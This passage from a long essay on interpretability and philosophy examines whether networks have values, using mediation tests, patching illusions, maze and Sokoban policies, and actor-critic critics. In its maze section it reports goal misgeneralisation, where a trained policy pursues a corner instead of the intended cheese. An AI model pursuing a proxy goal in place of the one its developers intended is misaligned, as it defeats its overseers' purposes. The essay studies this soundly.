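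The experiments therefore show that a direction related to pain and pleasure can influence Gemma's choice, but not that the choice normally depends on it. The researchers write that valence information "can influence" a decision, and that learned associations between words, a habit of following instructions or social scripts about pain could all explain their results. They also say the results do not establish that the model feels anything.

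### Beliefs are mediators too

A state can pass a mediation test perfectly without being a value. Suppose a prompt tells a model that the tea is in the cupboard and not in the drawer, and the model opens the cupboard. A state that represents where the tea is would mediate the whole effect of the prompt on the model's choice, but that state is a belief about the tea's location, whereas the value is the desire for tea.

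Mediation alone may not be enough to identify a value, as the toy network that chose between ice cream and soup shows. The network uses coldness $c$, weather $s$ and goodness $g = s \cdot c$. If the ice cream melts and warms up on a hot day, its $c$ falls and the network switches to soup, so $c$ mediates the change. If the weather turns cold instead, $c$ stays the same and $s$ mediates the change. In both cases, $g$ is also a mediator. A reasonable further condition is therefore *convergence*, meaning that a value should carry the effects of many different considerations and that a higher reading should favour an option whatever produced it. Coldness fails this condition because a higher $c$ favours an option in hot weather but counts against it in cold weather.

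Convergence alone isn't enough, since everything that affects a choice also converges on the choice. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that copying the network's entire last state before the output always reproduces the total effect exactly. Judged by effect size, this state would be the best mediator, but only because it already encodes the choice.

A more convincing experiment would separate wanting from believing, and the one with tasks behind two doors could be extended to do this. Swapping the state that represents the layout should send the model to the other door while it still aims for the same task. Swapping the evaluative state should change which task it aims for, and the model should then pick whichever door it believes leads to that task. If the two swaps had these effects whatever the layout, calling the evaluative state a "value" would explain something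 that calling it a "mediator" does not.

This fits the account of representation in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They argue that what a state represents depends on its role in the algorithm the network carries out, including what causes it and what it affects. Their test of whether a network carries out an algorithm, *causal abstraction*, starts with a translation between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. Changing a state and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. For the two doors, the algorithm would have one variable for the layout and another for how good each task is, and it would have to predict the choice under every combination of swaps.

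### Pushing a network into unnatural states

Interventions are informative only if the altered network still works as it normally does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this fails. Suppose the natural activations for some kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first number from one with the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each number occurs naturally. They also found that three popular methods, including methods that patch along a single average direction, moved activations away from their natural distribution in real networks.

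Unnatural activations created by an intervention are harmless if later layers don't respond to the unnatural part, since it then has no effect on the output. But if that part activates a pathway the network doesn't otherwise use, the intervention can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network in which this happens. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

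$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3,$$

so that $y = x$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The network ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Now suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has succeeded perfectly without touching the number that does the work. It used the variation in $h_1$, which has no effect, to switch on $h_2$, which has no variation.

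Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. In their task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model must complete the sentence with "Mary". Patching an entire component of layer 8 slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Patching a single learned direction within that component removed 46.7 percent of that preference. When they took out the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, patching removed only 13.5 percent.

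Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented distributed alignment search, the method for learning such directions, reject the word "illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that the supposed illusions are ordinary facts about how networks arrange information. It also applies the same check to $h_3$, the direction that really carries the signal in the toy network. Removing the part of $h_3$ that lies in combinations the output ignores lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion too.

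However, the result depends on scaling. Rescaling what remains of each direction to length 1 makes the patch give 5 for both the genuine direction and the illusory one. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine one. Either way, the check doesn't identify the genuine direction in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it here.

Their other objection is that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift still matters, because several components contribute to the answer and three shifts of this size would change it. Either way, if changing a direction shifts the model's output but changing the whole component does not, the direction is poor evidence of a value at work. In normal use the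 component changes as a whole, and that change doesn't push the model towards the wrong name.

The comparison with the whole state is also the best general check. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure what the network itself does at that point by the effect of copying the whole state. The effects of separate parts of a state add up approximately to the effect of the whole. Suppose that patching a learned direction in the medical leaflet example raised the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.75, but patching the whole state raised it only to 0.65. The rest of the state must then have lowered the probability by about 0.10.

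They found that learned directions had larger effects than the whole state at most of the points they examined, largely because the usual training objective keeps rewarding a bigger effect. Changing only the objective, so that it aimed for the network's own effect, removed most of the excess. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe and Bianco and Shiller's valence direction are not subject to this pressure, because they weren't fitted to maximise the effect of an intervention. Steering too hard with either can still produce unnatural states.

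### Backup pathways

A real mediator can also fail the test. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that when researchers disable a component of a language model, later components that are normally inactive can take over its function. The researchers may then conclude that the component was doing nothing.

Redundancy and cooperation between states can also hide a mediator. In each row below, the new prompt raises the probability of choosing A from 0.30 to 0.80:

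| How the state works | Only the state changes | Prompt changes, state frozen |
|---|---|---|
| It contributes alongside other pathways | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Another pathway can do the whole job without it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It has an effect only together with another state | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If another pathway can produce the whole effect, freezing the state makes no difference, so a researcher who tested only for necessity would miss the state's role. If the state works only in combination with another pathway, a researcher who tested only for sufficiency would miss it. The direct and indirect effects should add up to the total of 0.50, but they sum to 1.00 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. Vig and colleagues found that the effects roughly added up in GPT-2, which surprised them because the network isn't linear.

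Failing a test of necessity shouldn't disqualify a state from being a value. Someone might visit a sick friend out of both affection and duty, when either would have been enough. They would still have gone without the affection, but that doesn't mean they didn't care about their friend.

Still, redundancy can be used to excuse any negative result. Bianco and Shiller offer it as one explanation for the small effect of removing their valence direction at layer 15. If this explanation is right, disabling all the redundant pathways together should have a large effect. When they ablated all 16 attention heads at the most responsive site, the gap between the scores fell by only 0.06, so any backup pathways must lie outside those heads.

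### Several answers that pass the same test

A more general objection is that many incompatible explanations of a network can pass the same causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could search it exhaustively. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute the function alone, and these parts had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out, they found 159 that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

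The problem got worse as the networks grew. With five units per layer instead of two, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network to do up to four tasks at once reduced the number. Language models learn many tasks, which might constrain them more, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that someone would have to demonstrate this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a stronger result about causal abstraction. If the translation between the network's states and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network carries out any algorithm that solves its task. They even achieved perfect scores on a version of the Mary and John task using untrained language models with random weights. The translation itself had learned the task, much as a powerful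 enough probe could learn the rules of Othello.

One reply is to allow only simple translations, such as the weighted sums in an ordinary probe. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, simple translations passed the test only as the model learned the task, which suggests that they reflect something about the model. The researchers share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. There is also evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways.

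A better reply is to require that a translation also work on new cases, because there is no particular reason to expect one that contains its own solution to the training examples to work elsewhere. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complicated translation failed. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the best way to approach questions about which translations to allow is through generalisation and prediction.

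How much non-uniqueness matters also depends on the question. Méloux and colleagues count it as a conflict if the same algorithm appears to be in two places, but someone who wants to know what a network values may not care where the value is. For example, if the several preference directions in Gemma all give the same ranking of tasks, including unfamiliar tasks and under new instructions, they support the same conclusion about what Gemma prefers. If their rankings differ on a task, the researchers can offer it to the model and see which direction predicted the response incorrectly.

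Two interpretations are hard to distinguish when they predict the same choices under every intervention but describe different values. For example, a state could represent how good a task is or how much approval it is likely to bring. If the tasks that seem good are always the ones that bring approval, patching the state will have the same effect under either interpretation. A researcher would have to find or construct tasks that seem good but are unlikely to bring approval, or the reverse.

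## Goal representations in networks that navigate mazes

In a maze, a researcher can tell two possible goals apart by moving an object. Langosco and colleagues did this with networks they had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so heading for the cheese usually took the same moves as heading for the corner. They then put the cheese elsewhere.

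In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of these networks for the goal it had learned. To their knowledge, nobody had pinpointed a goal representation inside a trained policy network before.

### Cheese or corner

The network receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of the image. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese at a random spot in the top-right five-by-five block. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode.

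When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it, sometimes went to the corner instead, and in some mazes reached neither. Researchers call going to the corner instead of the cheese *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a network competently pursues something other than the intended goal.

Mini and colleagues tried to predict what the network would do from the layout of the maze. They used about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right as often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The network was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, or when it was far from the decision square, either in steps or in a straight line.

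The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because if the network weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Leaving out straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 percent, and across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the effect was absent in three and reversed in one. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered in the same way in all 13. An earlier blog post on the project, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), describes one maze in which the network went four squares out of its way for cheese, and another, with the cheese further from the corner, in which it didn't go even two squares out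 of its way.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values marked the cheese's location and moved when the cheese moved.

To test what these channels did, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze, a form of activation patching called *resampling*. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from another maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference. In 200 mazes, these replacements changed the most likely move at the decision square 11 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when the activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere. So the channels affect decisions mainly, but not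 entirely, through the cheese's location.

In a broader measurement, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 0.88 percent when the other maze had its cheese in the same place and 1.26 percent when the other maze was random. For 11 other channels, the changes were 0.60 and 0.54 percent. An average can miss large changes at a few important squares, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the result was a bit weaker than their hypothesis predicted.

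The most striking experiment changed a single activation out of the 32,768. Mini and colleagues set one number in channel 55 to +5.5, and the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. To measure their control over the network, they took the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_t$ of the correct moves along the shortest path to a target and calculated

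$$P = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_t)^{1/t},$$

which is a kind of average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A network with a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3 percent of the time, so this is far from full control.

Putting real cheese at the target attracted the network more strongly than any of these edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

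### A goal or a belief

A reader of the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the network's motivation and not just as its belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for a part of the computation that attracts the network to a place and tracks the cheese. On that definition, changing the network's representation of the cheese's location also changes its motivation. The definition is too broad, because it implies that a forged map changes a treasure hunter's motivation when it only changes where they dig.

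In Millikan's terms, the channel could be a description meaning "the cheese is here" or a directive meaning "go here". The two readings are hard to tell apart because the network was rewarded only for going to the cheese.

Another experiment supports the belief reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations of the whole layer in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it while the network ran made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes, the network then behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Removing a desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is, so this result fits better with removing the perception of cheese at one spot. Adding the vector had no effect,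 which makes sense if the network could already see the cheese. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different behaviour.

The network's structure is also a reason to favour the belief reading. Turner and colleagues point out that convolutional layers pass information only a short distance at a time, so an activation halfway through the network depends mostly on nearby parts of the image. The channels can therefore carry little information about how far the cheese is from a distant corner. Yet that distance was the strongest predictor of whether the network went to the cheese, so the network must compute most of the trade-off between cheese and corner in later layers.

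A defender of the goal reading could reply that the channels represent a desire that the pull of the corner sometimes outweighs. They could add that the channels aren't just copies of one map, since editing channel 42 affected behaviour only in certain parts of the maze, and the later layers seemed to use it very differently from channel 55. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

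To separate the two readings, one could train a similar network to approach cheese in mazes with a red border and avoid it in mazes with a blue border. The readings would then make different predictions:

| Border | If the channel means "the cheese is here" | If the channel means "go here" |
|---|---|---|
| Red (approach) | It marks the cheese, and editing it attracts the network | It marks the cheese, and editing it attracts the network |
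| Blue (avoid) | It marks the cheese, and editing it repels the network | It marks somewhere else, and editing it attracts the network |

The network that Mini and colleagues studied faced only the situation in the first row. If the channel turned out to mean "the cheese is here", the researcher could look for a separate state that differs between red and blue mazes and determines whether the network approaches the cheese. That state would be a much better candidate for a goal than the channel.

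### Whether there is one real goal

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, including the cheese and the top-right corner, and that the maze determines which one it follows. They also made a "top-right vector" by comparing each maze with a version in which the network could get further into the corner. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time made it ignore the cheese as well. The two effects didn't interfere with each other, which suggests that pursuing the cheese and pursuing the corner depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. Turner and colleagues add that even "cheese plus corner" is too simple a description of the network's goals.

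Someone could still argue that the network has a single, complicated goal, such as reaching places whose worth depends on both cheese and position. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, because any consistent pattern of choices will fit some goal of this kind.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that a single ranking of objects can predict much of how a maze agent chooses between them. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, most of them on one object and then on a second. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and scored each object based on the agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of pairs not used to fit them. Training did not require this consistency,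 since the agents had only ever had one goal object at a time.

But the top of the ranking need not be whatever the agent most recently trained to reach. In the model that Brown and Young propose, an object's score is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal scores highly enough. In the simplest version, with a required score of 2 and every feature starting at 0, training on a red cross and then on a black cross gives:

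| | Red | Black | Cross | Score of red cross | Score of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After further training on black crosses | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The second stage only has to make up the missing point, which it splits between "black" and "cross". Nothing lowers the value of "red", so the agent still prefers its old goal. Given a choice between the two goals, whose values differ by 0.5, the agent picks the red cross with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62. Real agents also kept the values from their first stage, and valued a new feature less if the new goal shared its other feature with the old one. The order of training explains only a small part of this, since a version of the model that ignored order fitted the data almost as well.

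A realist can accept all of this, because people also have several values and trade them off. But a realist can't assume that one true goal lies behind every conflict in a network's behaviour, or that the goal active in one context will be active in another. Brown and Young also fitted their scores to the agents' choices and did not look for the scores inside the agents. An instrumentalist could say that the scores already serve every purpose that attributing values to the agents is supposed to serve.

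### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

The puzzle game Sokoban requires much more planning than walking towards cheese, because the player must push boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in model of how the game responds to moves.

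Researchers trained probes to read from the network, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Across the board, these readings formed plans that usually connected boxes to targets. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and improved when the network had extra time to compute before moving.

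Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans by adding their probes' directions to its activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and used the directions to rule out the short route and point towards the long one. This made the player walk the long way in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, and push a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Adding random directions worked at most 34 percent of the time on average.

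The same goal can lead to many different plans, so a plan is still not a goal. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a sign that something more persistent produces the plans. When they forced a bad plan on a similar network and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

They had less success finding what made one plan better than another. A probe that predicted which target the network would fill next was moderately accurate, but using it to intervene changed the network's action as intended in only 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 49.3 percent for the probe that read the directions of boxes. They also found no representation of how good each plan was, though they have low confidence that the network lacks one.

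Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how the network works in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold planned paths and eight mark the locations of objects, mainly the targets. Fixed filters start paths next to the boxes and targets and extend them square by square. Negative activations at obstacles spread back along a path and erase it. Clearing the path channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

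The target channels, like the cheese channels, mark where something is. The targets are *goals* because the filters build plans towards them, and those filters are weights, which are the same in every level. This is a problem for the definition of operative values, because a goal built into the weights never changes in response to the input and so can't mediate the effect of any consideration. Researchers who searched only the activations could find every belief and plan in such a network and still miss what the plans are for. Realists could extend their definition to include weights, and this case suggests that they should.

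The network's preference for short paths is even harder for realists to explain. Training penalised each step, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path activations don't represent a path's length. The network tends to choose the shorter path because that path usually connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. So the network acts as if it values short paths because of the timing of its computation, without representing shorter paths as better. Deflationists are right about this preference, at least. Taufeeque and colleagues still argue that the network pursues a goal through internal planning, and they compare its path activations to a learned value function.

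### A language model in a grid world

Researchers can give a language model its goal in a prompt and change that goal without retraining the model. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes. It made optimal moves 97.3 percent of the time in seven-by-seven grids and 78.7 percent of the time in fifteen-by-fifteen ones. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit every time. But when two equally short routes led to the exit and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

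A small neural network, used as a probe to read the model's map of the grid from its activations just before it began to reason, identified the contents of about 70 percent of squares correctly, far more than a linear probe could. The probe found the exit in 83 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled many nearby squares as the exit.

The decoded maps offered a way to distinguish mistaken beliefs from weak pursuit of the goal. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs explain many of the model's failures. The test is a good idea, but the result is less convincing than it looks, because with only four possible moves, a wrong move will often be right on a slightly different map. Overall, the model's moves were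 optimal on the decoded map 82.5 percent of the time, compared with about 87 percent on the real grid. If the decoded map really guided the model, it should predict the moves better than the real grid does. The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the model and the exit, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 percent, and a conference poster by Arghal and colleagues shows that the share of exits the probe found fell from 83 to 56 percent. Meanwhile, a probe for the model's next move became more accurate, rising from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before reasoning, but even then the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. A researcher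 who looked only at the moment of action would therefore find a lot about the next move but less about where it was meant to lead. The model hadn't necessarily lost track of the exit, since it could still look back at the grid in its prompt.

There is also little evidence that the decoded map affects the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the model or the exit was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect. Patching worked only across all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is similar to showing the model another grid.

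The experiment with red and blue borders would be much easier to run on this model, because a researcher would only have to change the prompt to tell the model to stay as far as possible from the exit, leaving the grid unchanged. If the decoded map stayed the same and the moves reversed, the map would be a belief, and researchers could look for the goal in whatever had changed in the activations.

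## Critics and learned value functions as the seat of a learner's values

Researchers had to search the maze and Sokoban networks for anything that might be a goal, but many reinforcement learning systems include a critic, which developers add specifically to estimate how good each situation is. If a learner has values, the critic seems the obvious place to look for them.

### How a critic trains a policy

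*Actor-critic* methods train a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a measuring instrument rather than a second agent.

Critics usually estimate either $V(s)$, the total discounted reward expected from following the policy from state $s$ onwards, or $Q(s,a)$, the total expected from first taking action $a$ in that state and then following the policy. The difference, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the action's *advantage*, or how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state.

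The system doesn't know the true values, so it corrects its earlier estimates using its later ones. Suppose it acts in state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It can now compare its old estimate with a better-informed one. The difference is the *prediction error*:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, explains the idea with an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday, a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she lowers it to 60 percent. She doesn't have to wait for Saturday to learn that Monday's forecast was probably too high.

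Suppose a robot reaches a fork where $V(s) = 0.4$ and turns left. It gets no reward and arrives in a corridor where $V(s') = 0.7$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.23$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic raises its estimate for the fork to $0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.23 = 0.423$.

The same error also updates the policy. Suppose the policy converts a score for each turn into a probability, and both scores are 0, so left and right are equally likely. At the same learning rate, the standard update raises the score for left by $0.1 \times 0.23 \times 0.5 = 0.0115$ and lowers the score for right by the same amount. The probability of turning left rises from 0.5 to about 0.506.

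### The case for the critic

The critic does much of what one would expect a set of values to do. It rates very different situations on one scale, and because it is usually a neural network, it can rate situations the system has never encountered. It also satisfies the convergence condition well, since anything that bears on future reward can change its estimate, and a higher estimate means more expected reward regardless of what raised it.

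The critic also shapes what the policy learns. The robot at the fork received no reward, so the critic's estimates alone made it more likely to turn left. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a benchmark of 16 video games, some with separate networks for the actor and the critic. The separate critic pushed the policy towards experiences that contained more information about future reward, which the critic needs in order to learn. This usually made the agents worse at the games.

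One weakness of locating a learner's values in its critic is that the critic's estimates mix what is worth having for its own sake with what is only a means to it. Haas points out that grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding in itself but has a high value because it leads to coffee.

### Desires as states of a reward system

Some philosophers think human desires belong to a system like a critic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder holds that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. He built on an idea of Fred Dretske's, and argues from neuroscience that the brain's dopamine system is the common cause of the action, pleasure and attention that people associate with desire.

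Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, illustrates the theory with an example from Schroeder's later work with Nomy Arpaly. Juan, a novice dancer, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to repeat the step, he desires the smile or something it signifies, such as his partner's approval. The theory also explains why Quinn's man with the radios seems to lack a desire, since turning on a radio need not produce that signal in him.

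The Encyclopedia notes that learning-based theories at first seem less plausible than any other theory of desire it considers. They imply that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from reward. That sounds odd for an animal, but it makes these theories unusually easy to apply to a computer.

Yet the theory fits the maze network badly, because the game's code rewards reaching the cheese whether or not the network represents the cheese. The network's representation of cheese therefore doesn't drive its learning in the way Schroeder requires. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that animals are different. The environment doesn't score what they do, so an animal has to work out for itself how rewarding the taste of an apple is.

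Juechems and Summerfield suggest that animals do this by measuring how far they are from a desired state, or *setpoint*. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, so its distance from the setpoint is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. One unit of water reduces the distance to about 4.24, and one unit of food to about 4.47. Water is therefore more rewarding until the two shortages are equal. Juechems and Summerfield think people also acquire setpoints for such things as money and moral worth. If they are right, an animal's setpoints are better candidates for its values than its critic is, because the setpoints determine what counts as reward.

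Pober, like Schroeder, locates desires in the reward system, but identifies them with states that predict reward rather than states that respond to receiving it. In one example, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, buys one, and finds it far too sweet. In another, Marge expects to hate frog legs but loves them. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Homer didn't want the chocolate and that Marge wanted frog legs all along. Schroeder can reply that they were wrong about what they wanted, and that Homer really wanted a certain taste. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them.

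Pober's main argument is that desires make people try to get things, so desires must take effect before those things arrive. In a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues, monkeys received juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. Their dopamine neurons responded to the juice at first, but to the light after training. A critic's prediction errors follow the same pattern, because its estimate jumps when the light appears and the juice is then no surprise. If Schroeder is right that desires are states of the reward system, Pober's argument is a good reason to identify them with the quantity a critic estimates.

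Butlin, in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, also rejects Schroeder's account, because he wants to distinguish desires sharply from basic drives such as the drive for food. The summary on PhilPeople cites experiments on incentive learning as one reason. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that making rats hungry did not make them work harder for a food until they had eaten it while hungry. Butterfill, in *Preference aversion*, likewise separates hunger from desire, since an animal can have either without the other.

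In reinforcement learning terms, hunger helps determine how rewarding food is, while the rats' desire looks more like a learned estimate that only experience can update. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, lists desires and preferences separately from reward functions when describing how people value things. That also suggests that finding a learner's reward function does not amount to finding its desires.

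### Minds that evaluate

Haas argues that evaluation is as basic to the mind as thinking. On her account, the mind continually rates sensations, memories and actions as better or worse, and uses these ratings to select between them. Some of her evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the person's experience alternates between the two. People are more likely to see a picture associated with reward and less likely to see one associated with punishment, so reward seems to influence even what people perceive.

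Haas argues that evaluation is very common in the mind, alongside description. She considers but doesn't accept the stronger thesis that evaluation comes before perception and thought. Her weaker thesis still helps realists, because it treats evaluation as a real process with its own function. But that function is selection, so a critic that no longer selects anything wouldn't be evaluating in Haas's sense.

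Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, identifies desires with learned value functions more directly. He considers *model-based* systems, which learn how the world works and use this knowledge to plan. He imagines an agent called DEDRA, who acts on her desires, and a simple-minded demon who edits them. In the real system, her desires are the learned value function together with learned predictions of immediate reward, and the demon is the learning algorithm. If DEDRA has 10 points of desire for something that turns out to bring −5 points of reward, the demon lowers her desire for things like it.

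Byrnes concludes that such an agent usually pursues something other than reward. For example, a child learns that candy predicts a good feeling and comes to want candy. Later the child learns that certain brain signals predict the same feeling. By then the desire for candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error left to create a desire for the signals. The demon's simple rules also allow desires to be inconsistent, so whether a plan seems attractive to DEDRA can depend on how she thinks about it.

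A bolder proposal is that human preferences in general, including a commitment to freedom, are estimates made by a critic in the brain. Heroin seems to be a counterexample, because it would produce a very strong reward in almost anyone, yet most people who have never tried it don't want it. One response is that their aversion is a learned habit in the brain's actor. Another is that when people imagine taking heroin, they also imagine addiction and poverty, and the critic rates the whole prospect as terrible. The second response is plausible for deliberate choices, but less so for habits. The direct evidence for such a critic comes mostly from animals that predict simple rewards a few seconds ahead, so applying it to abstract ideals is a large extrapolation.

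### Forecasting reward without wanting it

The most basic objection is that a critic's estimate may be a belief rather than a value. When the estimate differs from the outcome, training changes the estimate, as it should if the estimate is a description. Training raised the robot critic's estimate from 0.4 to 0.423 because 0.4 seemed to be wrong.

Supporters of the evaluative theory of desire can accept this, because on their view a desire is a description of something as good. However, a critic describes how much reward the current policy will get from the current state. If the robot is next to an exit worth 1, but its policy always turns away and never comes back, an accurate critic would rate that square 0. The critic cannot separate how good an outcome would be from how likely the policy is to reach it, whereas a person who is certain of failing an interview can still badly want the job.

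Garcin and colleagues give an example in which the critic's information is almost useless for acting well. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and must accept good ones and reject defective ones. It only needs to know whether the current part is defective to choose correctly, but predicting future reward requires knowing how many parts are left. An agent that knew only what the ideal critic represents would have to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode early.

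The trained networks showed a similar division of labour. Compared with networks shared by the actor and critic, separate critic networks encoded 35 percent more information about which training level the agent was in and 48 percent less about which action it had taken. Separate actor networks encoded 20 percent less information about the level and 23 percent more about the action.

### Policies without critics

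If the actor and critic are separate networks, deleting the critic after training does not change behaviour, because the policy does not use the critic's output. In causal mediation terms, the trained critic's indirect effect on choice is zero. If the two share their early layers, deleting the critic's output layer also has no effect, although the shared layers keep whatever they learned from the critic's training.

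Some policies are trained without a critic. An older method called REINFORCE makes actions more likely if high total reward followed them. A critic makes learning more efficient by providing a baseline for that total, because the same total can be excellent in a hard situation and poor in an easy one. Other baselines can do this too. Group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced for language models in 2024, compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question. If two policies behaved identically for the same internal reasons, it would be strange for their values to differ because only one had trained with a critic.

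In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, Butlin (2022) defends a view of agency that doesn't depend on critics. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, including those trained with REINFORCE, are agents because their training takes account of how an output affects later inputs, and therefore of how useful the output is as a means.

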